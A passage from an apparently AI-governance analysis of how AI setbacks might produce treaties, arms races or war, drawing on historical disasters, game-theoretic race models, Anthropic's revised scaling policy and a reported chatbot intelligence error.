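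Epidemics have a less encouraging record. When SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread between countries in 2003, governments cooperated closely and contained it within four months. In 2005 they revised the International Health Regulations to strengthen the duty to report outbreaks and give the World Health Organization (WHO) more authority. The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa exposed further weaknesses, including the WHO's late declaration of an emergency. Experts called for better coordination, but no new binding agreement followed.

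COVID-19 led to a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members agreed to negotiate in December 2021 and adopted in 2025. It covers the sharing of pathogen samples, vaccines and other medical supplies, though negotiators left important questions about samples unresolved. The agreement gives nobody direct power to enforce it, and the United States has not joined. The urgency had faded before the negotiations ended. During the pandemic itself, scientists exchanged genetic data and developed vaccines very quickly, but richer countries bought most of the early doses for their own people, despite having set up a scheme to share them.

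During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, known as the hotline. In August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. The leaders of 1962 seem to have understood how badly the crisis could have ended, though near misses can also make people complacent. A narrow escape does not always lead to talks, and some shocks of the same era sped up weapons programmes.

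### Five conditions and eight cases

Researchers in AI governance have compared these cases and identified five conditions that seem to make an international agreement more likely:

- Existing institutions: a body with technical expertise, and with enough legitimacy to bring rival countries together and draft a text quickly.
- Clear attribution: unambiguous evidence of what caused the harm.
- Harm across borders: damage that directly affects several countries, so that they share an interest in preventing more.
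- Aligned politics: governments and powerful industries see an advantage in cooperating.
- Available solutions: technical or legal measures that somebody has already worked out.

Most of these are international versions of Kingdon's streams. The table applies them to each case. Its entries are judgements and several are debatable.

| Case | Institution | Attribution | Harm across borders | Politics | Solution | International result |
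|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Clear | No | Little interest in a treaty | Mostly domestic | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Clear | Yes | Aligned | Yes | Two binding treaties in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Clear | Limited | Uncertain | Partly in place already | Non-binding plan |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Fairly clear | Yes | Aligned | Yes | Binding limits in two years |
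| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Clear | Yes | Aligned | Yes | Stronger health regulations in two years |
| Ebola, 2014 | Yes | Clear | Yes | Weak | Partly | No new binding agreement |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Divided | Partly | Treaty in 2025, without enforcement or the United States |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | No single body | Clear | Only threatened | Aligned | Yes | Hotline and test ban within ten months |

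Chernobyl and the ozone hole fit the theory best, since both met all five conditions and led to binding agreements. The other cases fit less well. An international institution existed in seven of the eight cases, including those where little cooperation followed, and the two superpowers cooperated without one after the Cuban missile crisis. Perhaps an institution matters most when dozens of countries have to agree, since two governments can talk to each other directly.

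The Cuban missile crisis led to two new agreements, although it did no cross-border harm. Ebola produced none, even though it crossed borders and had a known cause. The COVID-19 treaty shows that governments can reach an agreement while they dispute the cause, though the dispute made cooperation harder. Governments also seem able to agree without knowing the cause in detail. The drafters of the 1986 treaty on warnings of nuclear accidents finished before Moscow disclosed the full extent of the damage from Chernobyl. They knew where the radiation had come from and that nobody had warned Sweden, which was enough for their purpose. Scientists were still confirming the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

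The politics column matches the results better than any other. All four cases with aligned politics led to binding commitments, and the only other case that did was COVID-19, where the treaty was late and weak. But this may be partly circular. The main reason to call the politics weak after Ebola is that no agreement followed, and if analysts judge the politics by the result, they can't use the politics to explain it. To avoid this, they would have to look for signs that were visible beforehand, such as DuPont's change of position or Soviet help with the guidelines before Chernobyl.

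The list also seems to omit a condition, which is that the disaster must reveal a problem that only an international agreement can fix. After Chernobyl, the problem was that countries had no duty to warn each other of an accident. Three Mile Island revealed no comparable problem, and by the time of Fukushima in 2011, governments had already fixed the most obvious one because of Chernobyl.

International agreements also do not always restrict the dangerous activity itself. The 1986 conventions dealt with warnings and help after an accident, and the health regulations dealt with outbreaks. The test ban restricted nuclear testing but still allowed the superpowers to test underground and build more weapons. Of these agreements, only the Montreal Protocol made countries phase out the product that caused the harm, and it came thirteen years after the first scientific warning, when industry had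 a replacement to sell.

### How a small reform becomes a template

By 1985, Three Mile Island had led to little internationally beyond voluntary inspections and some guidelines. Its larger effects came after Chernobyl, when people copied measures the earlier accident had prompted.

The clearest example is INPO, the inspection body that American nuclear companies set up in December 1979 and fund themselves. INPO writes standards for running plants, inspects each plant, and shares its evaluations and performance figures with all the members. Managers of a badly run plant therefore have to answer to people who do the same job elsewhere and who know that another accident would damage the whole industry. This puts more pressure on them than a voluntary code normally would, even though the government doesn't run the inspections.

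After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators. They modeled it on the American arrangement, with inspections by fellow operators, shared performance data and common standards. The American arrangement had worked for seven years, so they could see how the inspections ran and that companies tolerated the system. Without that example, it would have been much harder to invent such a system in the months after Chernobyl and persuade both Soviet and Western operators to accept it.

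The notification treaty has a similar history. Three Mile Island prompted the IAEA to review its emergency arrangements and issue guidelines on exchanging information, which the treaty's drafters turned into law in 1986. The hotline and the test ban may likewise have helped bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first agreement limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons in 1972. But that link is less certain, because much else changed in those years and it is easy in hindsight to find a predecessor for almost any institution.

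A template can also limit later agreements, because diplomats in a hurry will tend to reuse existing text, including its gaps. The guidelines that made the notification treaty possible covered accident reporting and information exchange, and so did the treaty. People who draft modest AI rules now may be deciding what governments adopt after a much larger disaster.

### What the famous cases leave out

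The researchers chose cases that were well documented, had clear beginnings and came up often in discussions of AI governance. They also wanted cases with different outcomes, which is better than picking only successes. But a disaster may be famous partly because a treaty followed it. Suppose a hundred disasters occur and ten lead to treaties. If eight of those ten become famous, along with eight of the other ninety, half of the famous disasters will have led to treaties, even though only a tenth of all the disasters did.

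Eight cases are also too few to test five conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most a quarter of them. The cases aren't independent either, since Three Mile Island helped shape the response to Chernobyl, and SARS influenced the rules in force when COVID-19 arrived. The comparison also leaves out other plausible examples, such as acid rain, the 1973 oil shock and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, which may resemble an AI setback more closely than a reactor fire does.

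A fair test also has to consider what would have happened without the disaster, which may only have hastened an agreement that governments would have reached anyway. Governments signed the treaties on Antarctica and outer space before any great disaster in either place. In late 2024 the Chinese and American presidents, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, agreed that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts with laying the groundwork.

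### What larger studies found

Studying many countries at once is one way to avoid the problem of famous cases. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) studied floods, storms and other natural hazards in 85 countries. Governments that had signed up to a UN programme on disaster risk rated their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and emergency planning. The researchers checked whether countries that suffered more in 2007–2011 raised their average scores more by 2011–2015.

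The study measured suffering by the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. It also compared each country with its own past, because a flood that would shock Canadians might be ordinary in Bangladesh. In Australia, for instance, storms and floods killed 21 people in the earlier period, nearly three times the usual number. In Canada they killed 15, less than half the usual number. Neither country's policy score changed much.

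Most of the 85 countries reported some progress, but those with worse disasters did not report more of it. If anything, they reported slightly less, though the relationship was very weak. The result held when Nohrstedt and colleagues used different measures of damage, compared the disasters with the previous 10, 20, 30 or 40 years, and allowed for national income, starting scores and types of hazard.

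The finding is limited because governments graded themselves, and one that had just handled a flood badly might have marked itself down even while it improved. The study also followed policies for only a few years and covered natural hazards and domestic measures, so it can't show how often accidents lead to treaties. The average can also hide large differences between countries. Chile and Japan both had unusually severe disasters, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly moved. The study is still good evidence against assuming that a worse disaster brings a better response. In the earlier formula, a setback may raise the probability of restraint much less than one would expect from its death toll.

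The political scientist Thomas Birkland has studied which disasters change policy. He uses the term "focusing events" for sudden events that harm or threaten a particular community and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. The visible damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over a law on cleaning up spills. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had fewer concrete results because its damage was less visible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised.

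Earthquakes and hurricanes differ even more. In a lecture, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) listed sixteen laws, programmes and sets of studies that followed earthquakes between 1933 and 1994, most of them in California. After an earthquake at Long Beach in 1933, California required safer school buildings. After one in the San Fernando Valley in 1971, it strengthened the rules for hospitals and began mapping dangerous faults. Two California laws followed the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, so a disaster abroad can prompt change at home. Birkland found that only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, had comparable influence on state policy. In 1977 Congress created a national programme to reduce earthquake damage, but it had no equivalent for wind until 2004, when it modelled one on the earthquake programme.

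Birkland's main explanation is that a large community of engineers and scientists keeps working on earthquakes between disasters. They had proposals ready, many of them for stronger buildings, whereas protection against hurricanes often means unpopular limits on where people can build. People also dread earthquakes more because they strike without warning. His study of congressional testimony supports the point about experts. Earthquake witnesses talked mainly about relief for the victims when discussing a specific earthquake, but about the national programme for reducing damage when they weren't. Hurricane witnesses talked about relief in either case.

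The same preference affects spending. Politicians gain more from generous help after a flood than from preventing the next one. In *Lessons of Disaster*, a later book that added aviation security and the September 11 attacks, Birkland argued that awareness turns into policy only when the media pay attention, the issue matters to much of the public, groups campaign on it, and policy ideas already exist. Even with a law in place, spending on prevention can remain small. Between 1988 and mid-1996, the American government's main programme for reducing damage from future disasters spent less than 2% of the amount spent on general disaster relief.

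Countries can also lose the gains they made after one disaster, sometimes because of how they respond to another. In 1997 the US government started a programme that helped local communities prepare for natural disasters, and supporters credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle from a 2001 earthquake. The Bush administration cancelled it that year. After the attacks of September 11, emergency policy focused mainly on terrorism, and Birkland argues that the country lost much of its earlier progress on natural hazards.

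Investigations do not guarantee learning either. Birkland's *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* describes five common patterns. Governments may change policy at once without investigating, as the United States did with the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance after September 11. They may publish a superficial report that protects officials. They may investigate but adopt changes that have little to do with the findings, or investigate well and then change nothing. Only the fifth pattern combines a careful inquiry with a fitting reform. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, for example, investigators' findings led NASA to inspect heat shields more closely. Birkland calls the emptier reports "fantasy learning documents".

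Interest groups help decide which pattern a disaster follows. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the debate, and that some groups then try to widen the issue while others try to contain it. After an AI disaster, campaigners would probably blame the whole industry, while developers would probably blame a fault in one product.

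### Which conditions AI meets

AI most easily meets the condition that harm crosses borders, because companies sell the same models in many countries and attackers can reach computers anywhere. But many setbacks would harm only one country. The nine-day blackout would be a domestic problem if the grid did not cross the border, and foreign governments might respond by asking for a copy of the accident report, as they did after Three Mile Island.

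Investigators would find it easier to attribute an AI-aided cyberattack than an engineered pandemic. After a failure like the blackout, they would have to work out whether the model, the company that deployed it or an outside attacker was to blame. The Chernobyl drafters' experience offers some hope that governments can agree to warn each other before they have a complete explanation. But foreign investigators of an AI incident might depend on the developer's records, whereas Swedish instruments could detect radiation from Chernobyl without Soviet help.

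AI safety institutions are roughly where nuclear safety institutions were after Three Mile Island, or a little behind. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT gained about 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, and the attention helped bring about national AI safety institutes and an international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The summit produced a declaration without binding duties. The institutes give governments some technical expertise, and they could become templates, as INPO did. But AI has no international body like the IAEA of 1986, which had its own experts and treaty lawyers, and members from both sides of the main rivalry.

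Proposals for international cooperation on AI are partly ready. Governments could agree to report serious incidents, have outside testers examine new models, or share information about attacks. Few of these proposals have the standing of the 1985 guidelines, which experts from rival countries had already worked through together. The understanding between Xi and Biden on nuclear launches suggests that such work is possible for AI, though it covered a narrow point on which both countries had an obvious interest in agreeing.

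Political support is probably the hardest condition to meet for any agreement that restricts AI development. Governments expect military and economic advantages from more capable systems, and developers have no obvious safer product to sell instead, as DuPont had with its replacement gases. A duty to warn other countries about an AI accident would require governments to give up much less. After a bad enough disaster, they might agree to one within months, as they did in 1986, but it would not restrict what developers build.

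## How a setback could speed up an arms race

A disaster may give developers reasons to build faster if governments leave them free to do so. Every defence ministry would learn from the nine-day blackout that an AI system can disable a power grid in midwinter. The system did it by mistake, but a weapon designed to do it would be valuable, and officials who wanted money for military AI could cite the blackout.

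The blackout would also make falling behind look more dangerous. A government that suspected sabotage might conclude that its rival had better AI than anyone had thought. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials in such a race could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was lagging behind a rival. It adds that a race would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety.

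Researchers have a little experimental evidence on what makes people in a race take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose each round between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a costly failure, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

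The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful with a maximum of 90% than with one of 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. When the researchers explored the data from 338 players, they found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had, with odds roughly 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis. Players who were behind also took more risks, but that result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Patterns found after predictions fail are weaker evidence, and these players endangered only themselves. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a more frightening accident would by itself make competitors careful.

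### The argument from defence

The most serious argument for speeding up AI development after a disaster is that only stronger AI can defend against AI. Suppose criminals use an AI system to find flaws in water companies' software and cut off water to several cities. Nobody can take the system back from them. Human engineers can't check all the software in time, so the companies need an AI at least as good as the criminals' to find flaws before the criminals do.

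Defenders can read their own source code, and a developer can give them a new model months before anyone else gets it. But they keep this lead only while the best models belong to people who will give them early access. If careful developers stop building models after the attack while hostile states and careless companies keep going, the lead shrinks and eventually reverses. Someone who is very worried about AI can accept this argument, because the defenders' lead matters more when the attackers' systems are more dangerous.

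The reply is that this argument shows why defenders need a lead, but not why the whole field should move faster. If attackers get each model six months after defenders do, faster development also brings attackers each new ability sooner. Defenders gain only if they can use the six months, and many can't. A water company might take a year to install a security fix that an AI wrote in an afternoon. Such a company would benefit more from money for installing fixes and preventing model theft than from a stronger model.

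The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A software repair can spread around the world in a day, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. The argument is weaker still for accidents. The grid system in the blackout was supposed to keep the power on, and a second AI supervising it would need similar access and might share its flaws. An AI that can find flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit, so rivals may treat a defensive programme as preparation for an attack.

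These replies do not resolve the case where a determined rival will carry on regardless and existing models aren't good enough for defence. In that case, slowing down is a real disadvantage, and its size depends on what the rival does next.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five parts:

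- Capability, c: how good a team is at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Safety, s: the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- Winner: the team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.
- Disaster: the winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
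- Enmity, e: how much a team minds losing to another team. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. With enmity of 0, it doesn't care who wins. With enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The result depends on what the teams know. With n teams, the safety levels are as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

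- Nobody knows any capabilities: s = µ / (n × e)
- Each team knows only its own: s = c / (n × e − e + 1)
- Everyone knows everyone's: the leader chooses s = (its lead over the second team) / e

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, with µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5. Team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, so A leads by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.2. To beat that, B would have to lower its own safety below 0.3, and winning that way would be worth less than 0.3 to B. If B lets A win, A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B values that success at 0.5, so the outcome is worth 0.3 to B. Since B gains nothing by lowering its safety to win, A wins and the chance of disaster is 40%.

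If enmity rises to 1, B gets nothing from A's success, so A has to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster rises to 70%, although neither team has become less competent. A smaller lead also raises the risk. With enmity back at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 would mean an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 or more would let A take every precaution.

The next table averages over all the capabilities that the two teams might have, with µ still at 1.

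| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. Such a team has an even chance of winning. If it lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, but it adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. At enmity of 0.5, the two effects balance when both teams are completely safe. Teams that know more can have more reason to cut safety, because a weak team learns that it can win only by taking risks, or a leader learns that its rival is close behind.

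### What a setback changes in the model

A setback that one country blames on another raises enmity, and in this model higher enmity never reduces the risk. It may also change the number of teams. If the blackout persuades a third country to start its own programme, the chance of disaster at enmity of 0.5 rises from 42% to 53% when everyone knows every team's capability, and from 0% to 33% when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If the government instead merges its laboratories into one project, these changes run in reverse. More teams usually mean more danger, but when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, a larger field can be safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

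What an accident reveals could raise or lower the risk. It might show a developer how capable its own system is without revealing anything about its rival's, which is the riskiest case in the table when enmity is 0.5. If investigators then published how capable both systems were, the average risk would fall from 56% to 42%, but the risk would be much higher if they found the two sides nearly level.

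The believed cost of disaster matters most for the hope that a setback brings caution. It doesn't appear as a separate quantity, because the model fixes a disaster at 0 and a team's own success at 1. But enmity is a comparison. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, it captures how a developer compares a disaster with a rival's victory. On any other scale of values, it works out as:

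enmity = (own success − rival's success) / (own success − disaster)

A worse disaster increases the denominator, so enmity falls. The values below are invented, and the last column assumes two teams that know each other's capabilities.

| After the setback | Own success | Rival's success | Disaster | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 42% |
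| Disaster looks worse | 100 | 50 | −100 | 0.25 | 23% |
| Disaster and rival's success both look worse | 100 | 0 | −100 | 0.50 | 42% |
| Rival's success looks much worse | 100 | −50 | −100 | 0.75 | 56% |

In the last three rows, the setback makes people equally afraid of a disaster, but the risk falls in one, stays the same in another and rises in the third. Greater fear of AI makes the race safer only if fear of the rival does not grow by a larger proportion. An accident with an obvious technical cause might therefore reduce the risk, while one that looks like sabotage might not.

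The model also predicts less risk if a setback leads engineers to precautions that put their team at less of a disadvantage. Doubling µ, which makes the advantage of cutting corners relatively smaller, lowers the risk from 42% to 23%, the same reduction as halving enmity.

But the model assumes that every team already knows how dangerous its own AI is, so it leaves out what may be the main benefit of a warning shot. A real developer may think its system is 95% safe when the true figure is 60%, and a setback could correct that mistake. The model also has a single race with one winner, and each team must decide whether to slow down before it sees what its rival does.

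### What later models add

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, a lead only makes a team more likely to win, and they vary how much a small lead helps. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are nearly decisive. States that discover a large gap compete less, and this usually outweighs the corner-cutting by states that discover a small gap. To illustrate the effect of not knowing a rival's capabilities, they quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

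*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can use a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits unless it catches up. A more hostile state that is fairly close behind may use the technology at once. A setback that damaged the leader's programme could therefore make the race more dangerous by bringing a distant, hostile rival close enough to take that risk.

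The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models in 2026 that give more reason for hope, because firms in them can watch and respond to each other. In the model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a steady rate and two firms choose how quickly to develop AI. When AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, racing is the stable outcome. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can slow down out of self-interest. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

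A setback that convinced both firms that the danger was high could move them from racing to restraint without any law. If it raised their estimate of the danger only to the middle range, whether each firm raced would depend on what it expected the other to do, and a public quarrel over blame would make it harder for each to expect restraint from the other. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

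The other model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), centers on trust. Each firm can stop for good, but it learns only after a delay whether its rival has stopped, and it isn't sure that the rival is the kind of firm that would ever stop. When firms have too little trust that their rivals would stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is high, two sensible firms will very probably stop. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped mostly helps, although at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Unlike the 2013 model, this one gives a clear reason to publish information after an accident, since a firm that stops needs its rival to see that it has.

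These models all show the direction of an effect under their assumptions. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also tried to gauge its size. He modelled three laboratories during the period in which AI goes from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human scientists. In his model, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

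Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and adjusted his model to match them, so only the figures for the common rule are results. Those figures depend heavily on the assumption that safety research keeps making progress during the extra months. Gan's comparison of two remedies is more useful for judging the response to a setback. If every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but could otherwise race, the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. After a disaster, governments may find it easier to require more safety work than to limit speed, but in Gan's model this would bring less than a third of the benefit of a speed limit.

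### The hydrogen bomb and Sputnik

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, nearly four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. The test hurt no Americans, but it ended their monopoly on nuclear weapons. That October a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, advised against rushing to build a hydrogen bomb. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging never to build one.

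President Harry Truman decided on 31 January 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb. By most accounts, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he saw no choice. Some Americans went further and argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had many bombs. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, with about 700 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

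The American stockpile grew from about 170 nuclear weapons in 1949 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Annual defence spending rose from about $14 billion in 1950 to $53 billion in 1953, though mainly because of the Korean War. In the race model's terms, Americans learned that their lead was smaller than they had believed and gave up caution to restore it. There is no way to know how much caution would have achieved, because nobody made the offer that Fermi and Rabi had proposed. Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb and might have continued whatever the United States did.

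The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The satellite was harmless, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a warhead to America. A month later a government panel recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. President Dwight Eisenhower, who knew from spy flights that the Soviet lead was exaggerated, rejected most of the plan. But he agreed to new agencies for space and for advanced military research, and to an education law that spent about $1 billion on science teaching and student loans.

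Many Americans still believed in a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that America was ahead. The United States kept building, and by 1967 it had 1,054 such missiles. So a shock can speed up an arms race even when the fear driving the race is mistaken. But Eisenhower's resistance shows that leaders with good information can refuse part of what people demand. Much of the money for schools and science also did no harm.

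Both events were successes by a rival and did no direct damage, so they are better evidence of how governments react to seeing what a technology can do than of how they react to a setback such as an accident.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two American senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters came just after the attacks of 11 September and convinced the government that it needed much more research on biological weapons. Spending on this research at the National Institutes of Health rose from roughly $50 million in 2001 to about $1.6 billion a few years later. In 2004 Congress set aside another $5.6 billion, over ten years, to buy vaccines and drugs.

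Much of the research needed high-containment laboratories, which have sealed rooms and filtered air so that staff can handle dangerous microbes. The number of laboratories at the second-highest safety level registered to work with the most dangerous microbes and toxins rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,495 in 2010. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that no agency was responsible for working out how many laboratories the country needed or what risk they posed together.

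In 2010 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland, had sent the anthrax. He had died before he could be tried, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the case. If the FBI was right, as seems likely, the attacker was a defensive researcher with access to the microbe, and the government responded with an expansion that gave many more people that kind of access.

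There were accidents too. In 2014 about 75 employees of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax that colleagues thought they had killed. The following year the army admitted that one of its sites had been mistakenly shipping live spores for about a decade. Nobody is known to have died in either case.

With 3.6 times as many laboratories, each would have had to become about 72% safer to keep the total number of serious accidents constant. Rules on security and background checks did become stricter after 2001, but nobody has shown an improvement on that scale. The response therefore probably increased the danger from accidents and insiders. Its effect on the overall danger from biology is harder to judge, because the same money paid for vaccines, treatments and expertise that would help in an attack or a natural epidemic.

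This case is the closest parallel to the argument for building AI for defence. The research had a defensive purpose, and some of it was useful, but it required more people to handle the dangerous material. Developers who respond to an AI attack by building stronger models for defenders would face the same problem. A thief can also copy a model without anyone noticing.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

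Competition can weaken safety commitments even without a disaster. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

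Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

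Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models were this capable, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

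The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires a public report on risks every three to six months and outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better safeguards and encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar plans.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who wrote in his own name, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though he accepted that people could easily have got a different impression. One critic who had got that impression commented on the LessWrong copy that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and said outsiders should hold the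 company to it. Another worry is that rivals may now expect Anthropic to drop other promises under pressure, and that regulators may take companies' voluntary pledges less seriously.

Gan's model supports part of Anthropic's reasoning. When one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets much less protection than it would from a common rule. But Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that pausing alone could leave the world less safe than not pausing. That claim depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals and keeping its influence only while it stays near the front. Gan's model can't test this because all its laboratories put the same effort into safety. A critic could also reply that almost any developer might say the same of itself.

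No setback caused the change, and Anthropic says it had not yet had to choose whether to pause alone. Expected competition can therefore be enough to remove a safety commitment before anyone has tested it. The companies' leaders seem to agree about the problem. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

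In Version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. After a disaster, that confidence would depend on whether developers let outsiders check what they were building, and each would have a reason to refuse because it feared its rivals.

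## How an AI failure could lead to war

A war could raise the risk of a final catastrophe even faster than a race could, either through nuclear weapons or by ending cooperation between the leading AI countries. If a great-power war would add about five percentage points to existential risk, as the partly invented figures used earlier assume, then a setback that made such a war ten percentage points more likely would add half a point.

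An AI failure could start a war in three main ways. An AI system could give commanders false information. An autonomous system could do damage abroad that its government never ordered, and the victim could blame that government anyway. Or a state could attack to keep a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI, perhaps after an accident showed how close the rival was.

### A chatbot and a cargo ship

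In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, American forces reportedly prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the mistake had come from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

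According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises CNN's account, the information about the ship's manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intelligence from intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

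Using AI to write up the answer may have done more harm than asking it the question. People know that chatbots make things up, so they are somewhat doubtful of an answer on a chatbot's screen. In the usual format, the answer looked as if a person had written and checked it, and officials treated it that way.

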